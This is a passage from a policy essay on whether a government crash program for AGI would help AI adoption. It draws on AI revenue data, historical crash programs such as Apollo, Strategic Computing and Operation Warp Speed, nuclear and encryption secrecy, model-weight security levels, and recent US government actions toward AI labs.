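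The claim that a crash program misallocates effort is strongest if better models do little for adoption, but AI companies' revenue suggests they do quite a lot. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Models improved greatly over the same period, and some uses, such as leaving an agent to write software for hours, were barely possible with earlier models.

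Sales also grew for other reasons, including better products and more computing power to serve customers. But improved capability probably contributed. However well a company trained its staff, it would not have handed a day's programming to a model that lost track of the task after ten minutes.

The number of firms using AI has grown much more slowly than AI revenue. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026) draw on a Census Bureau survey in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The comparison is loose because revenue also comes from consumers and foreign customers, but it suggests that much of the new revenue comes from customers who already used AI and now use more of it.

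McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found a similar split. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. One would expect this if firms have bought the tool but haven't yet reorganized their work around it, as happened with electric motors in factories. However, this share doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so a firm whose gain grew from 1 percent of profits to 10 percent would count the same in both years.

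So better models seem to increase use quickly among people who are ready for them, but raise profits across the economy more slowly. This supports a crash program less than it might seem to, because private companies are already training better models. A state program would speed up adoption only if it produced a better model sooner than they would and then let people use it.

### Chinese models in American firms

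China's government has put more emphasis on adoption. In her paper for the Commission, Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in AI in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was as high as $98 billion. Some Chinese provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, and Beijing subsidizes users' access to models. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for using AI in industry, public services and government. By January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one general index at about a quarter of the price.

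Luong thinks wide use could also improve the models. Chinese factories, robots and delivery networks that run on AI produce specialized data that American developers can't easily get, and Chinese developers can train on it. If she is right, a country that neglected adoption to build a better model would eventually lack some of the data it needed to improve that model. She says only that these advantages "may compound", and they would probably matter more for robots than for software. An expert interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School similarly says leading in language models doesn't automatically mean leading in AI for the physical world.

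Ding is more skeptical about China's ability to carry out such a plan. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. He told EIG that Chinese companies trailed well behind American ones in using cloud computing and industrial software. By his count, 159 American universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020–21, compared with 29 in China. He also points to the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country but gave its firms little reason to adopt the results. Government targets may not work much better in China. The university figures, though, predate the popularity of cheap Chinese models.

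Those models have since found customers in the United States. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release of 20 November, presents the results of an inquiry that began in April. The committee and the House Homeland Security Committee sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Homeland Security Committee reports that American developers have no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance businesses want. An AGI program would be a strange way to fill that gap, because a company that needs to sort customer complaints wants a cheap model it can modify.

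The committees also found that much of this use is hard to track, so their report can't show how much of the American market Chinese developers have won. They say much of China's apparent progress comes from harvesting the answers of American models. This complicates the choice between training and adoption, because a better American model could help Chinese developers make a better cheap one, unless its owner kept it away from them.

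Ding's theory makes the committees' findings less alarming than they believe. Britain benefited from French inventions, and an American delivery company that saves money with a Chinese model still becomes more productive. The committees worry about what happens later. They cite the $5 billion program Congress had to fund to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that had already downloaded a model could keep running it after such a cutoff, but it would stop getting better versions, and it would fall further behind the faster AI improved.

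## What earlier government crash programs achieved

The record of earlier crash programs should show whether they suit a bomb better than a technology that millions of people have to adopt. The innovation policy scholars Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) examined part of that record in *Technology policy and global warming*, when politicians were calling for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program against climate change. They wanted strong government support for clean energy but thought both models were wrong for it.

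Like Deborah Stine, they point out that the bomb and the Moon rocket had only one customer, the government, while clean energy needs many kinds of buyers, from power stations to dairy farms. Each buyer has to compare an early version, often expensive and unreliable, with equipment that has worked for years. Engineers then learn from the first buyers how to improve the technology, so adoption and improvement reinforce each other for decades, a process that starts at about the point where a program aimed at one breakthrough ends.

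In a version of the essay for the British foundation Nesta, Mowery and colleagues describe government programs that worked better, including several in computing. Britain and France also had experimental computer networks by the early 1970s, but the American ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, connected a larger and more varied set of institutions, and its users helped improve it. The Pentagon paid high prices for early chips and often required the supplier to share its production methods with a second company. This requirement spread knowledge through the industry, whereas a secret national project would try to contain it.

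Mowery and colleagues weren't writing about AI, and their argument about demand doesn't apply to it. They think clean energy lacks customers because the price of fossil fuel doesn't include the damage it does, so governments have to create demand. AI companies already have plenty of paying customers. The argument about slow learning by users applies to AI much better.

### Five programs compared

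Apollo's goal suited a crash program. When President Kennedy announced it in May 1961, the United States had put one man in space, for 15 minutes. But physicists had understood the mechanics of the trip for centuries, and engineers were already developing the engine that would power the Moon rocket. Astronauts landed in July 1969, five months before the end-of-decade deadline. After the White House and Congress cut NASA's budget, the agency canceled the last three planned landings in 1970. Nobody else wanted to pay for them, and the flights ended with the sixth landing in 1972. Apollo was one of the biggest early buyers of integrated circuits, which it used in its guidance computer, and this probably did more for the economy than the rocket did.

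| Program | Goal | State of the science at the start | Buyer | Cost in money of the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1961–72 | People on the Moon by 1970 | Principles known, rockets reaching orbit | NASA | About $20 billion | Landed in 1969 |
| Synthetic fuels, 1980–86 | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | Chemistry proven, costs uncertain | Fuel companies and their customers | Up to $88 billion authorized, a few billion committed | Less than a tenth of the target |
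| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that reason by logic | Promising in the laboratory | Nobody in particular | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Working prototypes that the market ignored |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machines that see, speak and reason | Promising in the laboratory | The armed forces, then industry | $1 billion | Useful parts, no machine intelligence |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 | Target protein known, new vaccine type in early trials | The government, for the public | About $18 billion by late 2020 | Two vaccines in use by December 2020 |

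### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

The Strategic Computing Initiative is the closest American precedent for a state AGI program. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for risky research, ran it from 1983 to 1993. Its planners imagined computers that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace it partly to Ronald Reagan's defense buildup and partly to fear of Japan, which had just announced its own AI program.

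Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for big advances. He drew them as layers of a pyramid with machine intelligence at the top, and wanted to follow the research wherever it led. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the plan to Congress and the armed forces, who wanted products. So the plan also promised a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic copilot for the air force and battle-planning software for the navy. Engineers had to build these on a fixed schedule while researchers were still trying to invent the necessary methods.

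The aerospace company Martin Marietta built an eight-ton autonomous vehicle that found the road with a video camera. In May 1985 it drove 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace, which DARPA said was 100 times as fast as any autonomous vehicle before it. The company then discovered how hard computer vision is. Low autumn sun glittered on the pebbles in the asphalt, and shadows and repair patches hid the edge of the road. One vision program worked only on flat ground. Its replacement handled hills but not curves, and the program that handled both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

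Martin Marietta had to pass a demonstration every few months, so its engineers concentrated on whatever the next one required. A subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked on the road but not in a parking lot. University researchers were supposed to test riskier ideas on the vehicle, but it was nearly always busy. Carnegie Mellon eventually got money for its own van. By 1991 a student there had trained a small neural network, a program that learns from examples, to steer the van by watching a person drive. Today's AI descends from that approach, which was not near the top of Kahn's pyramid.

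The results were mixed. Speech recognition and language software met or beat their 1983 targets. The navy got two usable planning systems, and some people thought a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid everything DARPA spent on AI during the initiative. But DARPA canceled the army's vehicle and the air force's copilot. It had also hoped for a general-purpose expert system (software that applies rules taken from human specialists), but nobody managed to build one.

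Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management plan, none of which lasted. They think a government can plan something like the Apollo spacecraft because the parts already exist or are within reach, whereas DARPA was trying to schedule inventions. Near the end, the agency quietly changed its goal from machine intelligence to very fast numerical computing, and Congress never asked what had happened to the original goal. A program is easy to redirect in this way when nobody can measure its goal.

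John Alic, who reviewed the book in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), thinks "failure" is misleading because the aims were so varied and military technology can take 15 to 20 years to reach the field. But his figures on civilian benefits are discouraging. About 90 percent of the parallel computers that Thinking Machines, the initiative's best-known hardware company, built before its bankruptcy went to federal agencies or defense contractors.

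Strategic Computing was also small, at about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.002 percent of US GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 200 times that share. The program is therefore fairly good evidence that officials can't schedule breakthroughs, but we can't infer much from it about what a much larger budget would achieve.

### The Japanese program that frightened Washington

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its engineers wanted to give a computer facts and rules, such as "whales are mammals" and "mammals breathe air", and have hundreds of processors work together to deduce what followed. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the staff at around 100 young engineers.

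Researchers on Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project largely built what they had promised. Their biggest machine had 512 processors, and according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, the system was the fastest and largest in the world for this kind of work. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains from running processors in parallel and the use of logic to design machines and software together. But ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers had reason to buy a specialized one, and hand-written rules proved a poor way to capture human knowledge.

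Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world, not trying to make Japanese industry more competitive. By that standard the project did reasonably well. The economist Watkins, citing a 1992 New York Times report, says it trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Jeffrey Ding thinks this kind of broad technical training decides who gains from a technology. But Japan could have paid for the training without building any machines.

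The Fifth Generation project may have had more influence outside Japan. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks it changed how other governments organized research, since European companies and universities had had very little contact before. Roland and Shiman write that it alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did. Yet the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the following decade, and some supporters of Strategic Computing later said that Japan had been on the wrong track from the start. Congress was right that a rival was spending money on AI, but the spending was very weak evidence that the rival was about to win.

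### When the science worked and the market didn't

Both AI programs depended on methods that didn't work well enough, but the science doesn't explain the failure of the synthetic fuels program. Germany had run much of its war effort on fuel made from coal, and South Africa was still making it. In 1980, after the oil shocks of the previous decade, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help private companies make synthetic fuel in the United States, through loan guarantees and guaranteed prices.

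When the government guarantees a price for fuel, it pays more as the market price falls. Suppose it guarantees $60 a barrel for 500,000 barrels a day. If oil sells for $35, the government pays the $25 difference, or about $4.6 billion a year. If oil falls to $15, it pays about $8.2 billion a year for fuel that customers could buy elsewhere at a quarter of the guaranteed price. Oil prices had been falling for years when Congress cut off the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's money in December 1985, and they halved within a few months. The developers of the largest plant, in North Dakota, had already defaulted on a federally guaranteed loan. The engineering was sound, since the plant went on making gas from coal for decades after the government took it over and sold it.

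Government energy research followed the same cycle. Mowery and colleagues report that the Energy Department's research budget fell from over $10 billion around 1980 to below $6 billion by the mid-1980s, in 1992 dollars. They argue that such swings discourage private investors, who can't tell how long a policy will last.

### Buying vaccines before anyone knew they worked

Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, is the best precedent for advocates of a state AGI program because it sped up a product for the whole public and left private companies to make it. A drug company normally waits for trial results before it prepares for mass production, since it loses the money if the product fails. Warp Speed took over much of that risk by paying most of the vaccine companies it backed to start manufacturing during the trials. It backed six main candidates, based on three different technologies.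 If each had an independent one-in-three chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was 91 percent.

The government also guaranteed sales. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. Developers knew what a vaccine had to do, because the Food and Drug Administration had asked for one that reduced disease by at least 50 percent in a placebo-controlled trial. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines reduced it by about 95 percent, and both had emergency authorization by 18 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

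The COVID-19 vaccines drew on much older research. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to copy, and work on this kind of vaccine went back about three decades. The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much that earlier research mattered. In 1997 President Clinton invoked Kennedy's Moon speech and set a goal of developing an HIV vaccine within ten years. There still isn't one, because nobody has found a reliable way to make the body block that virus.

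Warp Speed disrupted supply for other buyers, as critics of a DX rating for AI would expect. Horizon Therapeutics ran short of a drug for thyroid eye disease because priority orders for vaccines took the drug's production slots at the factory. The program also did not solve adoption. By the summer of 2021 the country had more doses than people who wanted them, and about 30 percent of Americans never completed the first course.

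### How much five cases can prove

Apollo and Warp Speed started from science that was nearly ready, had a test of success that outsiders could check, and had a government willing to pay for the result regardless of market demand. The two AI programs lacked at least the first two. The synthetic fuels program had both, but it depended on ordinary customers buying the fuel at a price that covered its cost.

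This pattern fits what Mowery and colleagues argue, but it is weak evidence. There are ten ways to pick two programs out of five, so a trait that two programs share and that has nothing to do with success has a one-in-ten chance of belonging to exactly the two that succeeded. A historian who checks twenty such traits should expect about two perfect matches by luck. For example, a general helped run both Apollo and Warp Speed, but that probably isn't why they worked. The five are also famous cases, chosen partly because people remember how they ended.

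It is also hard to know what would have happened without the programs. Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, had started work on its vaccine months before Warp Speed existed, and Pfizer took no American money for development. Britain, China and Russia also had vaccines within about a year. Warp Speed helped the United States get doses sooner, but nobody can say exactly how much sooner.

The condition about science is the hardest to use in advance. Kahn was among the best-informed people in the field and thought AI was ready in 1983, but in hindsight it clearly wasn't. In early 2020 many experts made the opposite mistake when they thought a Covid vaccine within a year was unrealistic.

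### What advocates can take from the record

An advocate of a state program can argue, with good reason, that the AI programs of the 1980s failed because their methods didn't work, while today's clearly do. Kahn had to rely on laboratory demonstrations, but today's developers sell systems that write software for hours at a time, and private investors are risking far more on further progress than any government did then. This doesn't settle whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. DARPA's speech recognition also improved on schedule, but general-purpose reasoning, the program's main goal, never arrived.

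The advocate's other good precedent is Warp Speed, in which the government kept several companies competing and paid Pfizer only for a product that had passed a regulator's test. It supports only that kind of program, which looks more like the long contracts the congressional commission asked for in 2024 than like a single secret project. Warp Speed would be hard to copy for AGI, which has no agreed test. A guarantee to buy the product would also change less, because AI companies are already building as fast as they can get chips and power, whereas vaccine makers feared being left with doses nobody would buy.

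Adopting AI also differs from adopting a vaccine. A clinic can give a vaccine in a few minutes without reorganizing itself, but a hospital would probably have to reorganize to get much benefit from AI. Guaranteed purchases would make more sense for something that buyers want but companies have little reason to supply, such as the cheap American open-weight model that the House Homeland Security Committee found to be missing.

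## How state ownership and secrecy could slow the spread of AI

Operation Warp Speed left the vaccine companies independent. If the state owned the AI labs instead, officials would have to decide who could use each new model, and fear of Chinese theft would often give them a reason to refuse.

State ownership and secrecy don't have to go together. Britain's nationalized mines sold coal to any buyer, and private contractors build secret aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose concentrated control under any owner, but most of the evidence on its effects comes from historians and economists who weren't writing about AI.

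### From one secret to one supplier

Suppose an engineer at a nationalized lab finds a way to halve the computing power a model needs to answer a question.

First, the government classifies the method. Officials can normally classify only information the government owns or controls, so owning the lab would be enough. Researchers elsewhere can't build on the method, and some may spend a year rediscovering it because they don't know it exists. To stop them from publishing their own version, Congress would need to create something like Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that such information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

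Next, only people with clearances may study or use the method. Most foreign researchers lose access, and so do small companies that can't afford vetted staff and guarded rooms. The project then limits what each of its own teams learns to what its job requires, so its chip designers may never hear of a method that would have changed their design. Outsiders can no longer check the method either. If it makes the model slightly worse at calculating drug doses, no university team can test for that and warn hospitals.

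Finally, a single owner, the state, would decide who gets access to AI. If an official turned down a dentist with an unusual idea for a product, she couldn't take it to a rival lab. Officials would also have a reason to refuse, because they would hear complaints about a leak but not about a product that was never built.

### What secrecy did to research

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start nuclear secrecy and later attacked it. In 1939 and 1940 he pressed colleagues to withhold papers on splitting uranium, and they eventually did, without a government order. One of the unpublished results showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks their program might have gone very differently if they had seen the American figures.

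In December 1945, Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had kept American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who could share information with each other, worked this out and told the US government in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without compartmentalization the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe, but he was guessing, and he had a grievance.

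Szilard's smaller example is more convincing. The navy had developed a way to enrich uranium that the army's project didn't adopt until 1944. According to Szilard, the army adopted it only because at least two scientists broke the rules and passed the information on. An army representative said the resulting plant shortened the war by a week. General Groves defended the compartments, saying the leading scientists would have been "frittering from one thing to another" if he had shown them the whole project.

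Secrecy may hurt AI research more, because labs often build products on one another's ideas. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later.

The best measurements of how secrecy affects research come from wartime patents. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. Nearly all the orders ended in November 1945, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared the secret applications with ordinary patents from the same field and year.

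Among firms outside the government's research program, patents that had been secret only briefly were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those that had been secret longest. Most of this gap came from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and it then faded. So secrecy mostly delayed work that built on the original ideas rather than preventing it. But firms that received many secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960.

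Gross found that secrecy orders had no detectable effect on citations for the government's own research contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. A state AI project might therefore keep its own contractors productive while holding back everyone else. Gross also found that the orders kept inventions secret, since new technical terms from the patents spread through books only after the orders ended.

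This is fairly strong evidence that forced secrecy slows outside research. It has little bearing on state ownership without secrecy, and Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents. The evidence that compartmentalization slows research inside a project is weaker, because it is mostly recollections.

### Nuclear power before and after 1954

The closest American precedent for state ownership of a whole technology is the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The Commission could license private uses, but it first had to report on each kind of use to Congress, through the president, and wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. Except for research, it couldn't license any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A uranium reactor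 makes plutonium as it runs, so this ruled out private nuclear power stations.

Restricted Data included information about atomic power as well as weapons. A utility's engineers had to pass an FBI investigation before they could see it, and anyone who disclosed it to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The same law required the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas", but let officials decide what was safe to release.

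Congress replaced the law in August 1954.

| Subject | 1946 act | 1954 act |
|---|---|---|
| Private power reactors | Effectively banned | Allowed with a license |
| Nuclear fuel | Government owns all of it | Government still owns all of it |
| Restricted Data | Secret from creation | Still secret from creation |
| Test for releasing data | No adverse effect on security | No "undue risk" to security |
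| Business access to data | Mostly for defense work | Permits for civilian work from April 1955 |

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* only partly relaxed government control. The government still owned the nuclear fuel, and Congress didn't allow private ownership of it until 1964.

Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, write that limits on information thwarted commercial uses of nuclear energy before 1954. Industry representatives told Congress in 1953 that they couldn't make progress without more data. But Walker and Wellock don't suggest that utilities would otherwise have built reactors. Forecasts at the time showed no immediate need for them, and Congress changed the law mostly because it feared losing prestige to Britain and the Soviet Union.

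Once private companies could build reactors, few hurried to do so, even though the Commission offered to do research for them and lend them fuel for free for seven years. By August 1955, five companies or groups had announced plans. Other companies saw unsolved engineering problems, some risk of a terrible accident, and costs that were sure to be higher than for coal or oil. A 1957 business symposium concluded that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. In December 1963, an American utility for the first time chose a reactor because it expected the power to be cheaper than power from coal.

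The law blocked private nuclear power for eight years, and then cost, engineering and risk held it back for about nine more. Walker and Wellock don't estimate how much of the delay each caused. The law itself probably delayed private nuclear power by less than eight years, because reactor designs were still immature for most of that time.

Secrecy continued to affect some private research after 1954. Quist reports that four companies stopped work on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium in the 1960s because the Commission asked them to. Urenco, a European consortium, later made centrifuges a commercial success and now runs a large enrichment plant in New Mexico. The Commission's request can't fully explain why this success came from Europe rather than the US, since the US government canceled its own centrifuge plant in 1985.

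Other countries' experience with nuclear power suggests that state ownership itself doesn't slow a technology's spread. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a large nuclear station in 1956. Both were state-owned and came before the first full-scale American plant. France's state-owned utility later built reactors so quickly that they supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity by 1990. The history of nuclear power is good evidence that banning private use delays it, but poor evidence that a state owner can't spread a technology when it wants to. A similar ban on AI would probably do more damage because AI already has paying customers, whereas utilities without nuclear power could keep burning coal.

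### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption is more like AI than nuclear power is, because ordinary businesses had many uses for it and anyone could copy the software. US intelligence agencies worried that foreign governments and criminals would use strong encryption to hide their messages. Quist notes that the National Security Agency had already tried to extend the "born secret" idea to cryptography by voluntary agreement.

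In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995, a French researcher broke one in eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations. Breaking the 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the US would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

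The controls affected Americans too. Netscape made a version of its web browser with strong encryption for the United States and one with weak encryption for everyone else, but many Americans used the weak one because it was easier to get. Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around the controls by printing its code in books, which the controls didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

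The government investigated PGP's author for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. In January 2000, the government let companies export strong encryption to most countries after a single review. By then foreign companies were selling strong products, and American companies wanted secure online shopping. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using weak keys left over from the export restrictions.

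This is useful evidence that controls don't fully contain a popular technology and are costly to maintain, but weaker evidence that they slow adoption much, since online shopping grew very quickly in the same years. The government also never owned the software companies.

The comparison fits open-weight AI models best, because people can copy and run them as they could PGP. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, which is much easier to control than software that anyone can copy. A state could therefore keep control of the newest models for longer than it kept control of encryption, and do more harm by keeping them from people who could use them.

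### Who could check the owner

Nuclear power also shows the risk of having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. The 1954 act required the Atomic Energy Commission to make weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock think these jobs proved incompatible and gradually damaged the agency's credibility on safety. In 1956 the commission allowed a group of utilities to build an experimental reactor near Detroit despite its expert advisers' reservations. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. Congress separated regulation from promotion in 1974.

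A government that owned the leading AI lab would have a conflict of interest whenever its safety tests could delay a model it wanted. Secrecy would make that conflict harder for outsiders to see. In March 1950, two months after President Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on it by Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

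Officials can also use secrecy to protect themselves from interference. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying in 1950 that nobody could set up another Manhattan Project in peacetime, because the secrecy it needed "to avoid interference" was possible only in war. Quist takes this as a sign that Groves's secrecy rules may have served partly to keep other officials out of his command.

Private owners also have accountability problems. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because each can make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. Several executives now make such decisions about AI, but under nationalization the president might make them all while also controlling the nuclear arsenal. However, voters can remove a president and Congress can demand documents, whereas Anthropic chose what to redact from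 METR's assessment.

There is fairly good evidence that combining secrecy, promotion and regulation weakens oversight, but it does not show that a public owner would be less accountable than a private one.

### Guarding the weights without hiding the research

Advocates of a state project are right that some secrecy is necessary, partly because anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. In a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of protection for model weights, from level 1, which can stop amateurs, to level 5, which could plausibly withstand a top-priority attack by a leading state. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

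The labs are probably a long way from level 5. The security researcher Lisa Thiergart guessed in *Security*, an undated talk, that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. She stressed that the labs don't publish this information.

But a lab can keep a model's weights on a few protected servers and still let millions of people send it questions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 sites built for this purpose, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. This arrangement would mainly hurt people who want to modify a model or run it on their own machines, as a hospital might if it can't send patient records elsewhere.

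Research methods are much harder to protect, because an engineer can give one away in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 kinds of attack on methods and recommend stricter compartmentalization against stronger attackers. At the two strictest levels, researchers might work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting, and accept limits on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than guarding weights does, but they don't say whether the added security would be worth the lost productivity.

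They say that a lab could reasonably choose security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. A state project that did the same could protect its weights, its most valuable file, and still let its scientists talk to one another. Aschenbrenner's case for guarding the methods just as closely is strongest if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, since a stolen method would then be worth far more.

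Neither kind of protection requires the state to own a lab, although the highest security levels may require the state's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the necessary hardware, software, vetting and buildings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules meant to bring data centers to level 5 with the least loss of productivity.

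### Companies keep secrets too

Private labs already withhold a lot. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023, it left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Anthropic's early limits on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber features were also the companies' own choice. A small hospital that wants to find security holes in its network is no better off being refused access by a company than by a government official.

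This weakens the objection to state secrecy, but private and state control differ in two other ways. AI researchers can take what they know to a new employer, and rivals often find the same method independently. Classification would make it a crime for researchers to use that knowledge in their next job. A company also loses sales when it turns customers away, so it has a reason to find a safe way to serve them. Private ownership still doesn't guarantee access, since the government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market without owning Anthropic.

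If nationalization left only one lab at the frontier, customers would have no alternative to it, regardless of its secrecy rules. The same would happen if one private company pulled far ahead, so this is an objection to monopoly rather than to state ownership itself.

### Releasing older systems

A state could keep only its newest systems secret and release older ones on a schedule. It could also keep the model open and classify only what the armed forces add, such as targeting data, much as the public can buy jet engines but not bomber plans.

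If the state released its AI improvements on a schedule, the effect on outsiders would depend on the length of the delay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If the state held back every improvement for a year and nobody else discovered any of them, outsiders would need about 2.8 times as much computing power as the state for the same performance. After a two-year delay, they would need eight times as much. These are upper limits because independent discoveries would shrink the gap. With a six-month delay, outsiders would need at most 1.7 times as much, which most users could probably tolerate.

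Officials might not keep to the schedule. Four agencies reviewed the wartime patents that Gross studied, and any one of them could get a secrecy order imposed. To lift an order early, one agency had to ask and the other three had to agree, which took two to six months. If each of the three agreed 80 percent of the time, only about half of the requests would succeed. An official complained in 1945 of a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. A fixed release date would reduce this problem by requiring someone to justify any further delay.

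Officials can also release too much. After 1954 the government declassified a lot of nuclear information to help industry and influence foreign programs. According to Quist, some of it helped other countries toward nuclear weapons more than expected, and India's nuclear test in 1974 added to concern about this. In 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict some of that information again, but the department couldn't take back what people had already read. An AI owner can't take back downloaded weights either, so it is safer to offer a model through the owner's servers, where access can be shut off later.

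### Public ownership with open access

Some people want public ownership because they expect it to make AI more available. Schneier and Sanders, for example, want a public owner to run the labs for the public good.

A government can own a military technology and still let the public use it, as the United States does with the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose signals are free to everyone. During the 1990s it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be off by up to about 100 meters, and kept a more accurate one for the armed forces. It stopped in May 2000, and civilian receivers became roughly ten times as accurate. By then the military could deny the signal to enemies in one region without affecting everyone else.

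AI would be harder to open to the public than satellite navigation, because people can misuse it in more ways and officials may not find an equally precise way to block only their enemies. A satellite can also serve another receiver at no extra cost, while each additional AI user needs computing power. A public owner with too few chips would have to raise prices or make people wait.

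## What government control of AI companies has looked like since 2025

Since November 2025, the US government has compared an AI program to the Manhattan Project, tried to make a company drop its limits on military use, and forced two leading models off the market, all without owning a share of any AI lab. The forced withdrawal is the clearest case of state control slowing the spread of AI, and officials needed only export law to do it.

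| Episode | Power the government used | Dates | Effect on users and researchers | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Executive order to the Department of Energy | Since 24 November 2025 | More computing and data for approved scientists | Classified data on the platform |
| Dispute over military use of Claude | Threat to use the Defense Production Act, then a supply chain label | Since February 2026 | Federal agencies had to change supplier | How the armed forces used Claude |
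| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export license requirement | 12–30 June 2026 | Everyone lost Fable 5, including foreign staff at Anthropic | The government's own assessment of the risk |
| White House accord | None, since companies signed voluntarily | 29 September 2026 | None so far | Audit reports, which go to company boards |

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and called the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data on one platform, where researchers could train models for science and build AI agents to test hypotheses, but he did not ask for AGI. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.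 Officials can check that last goal fairly easily, but the department's broader aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade is much harder to measure.

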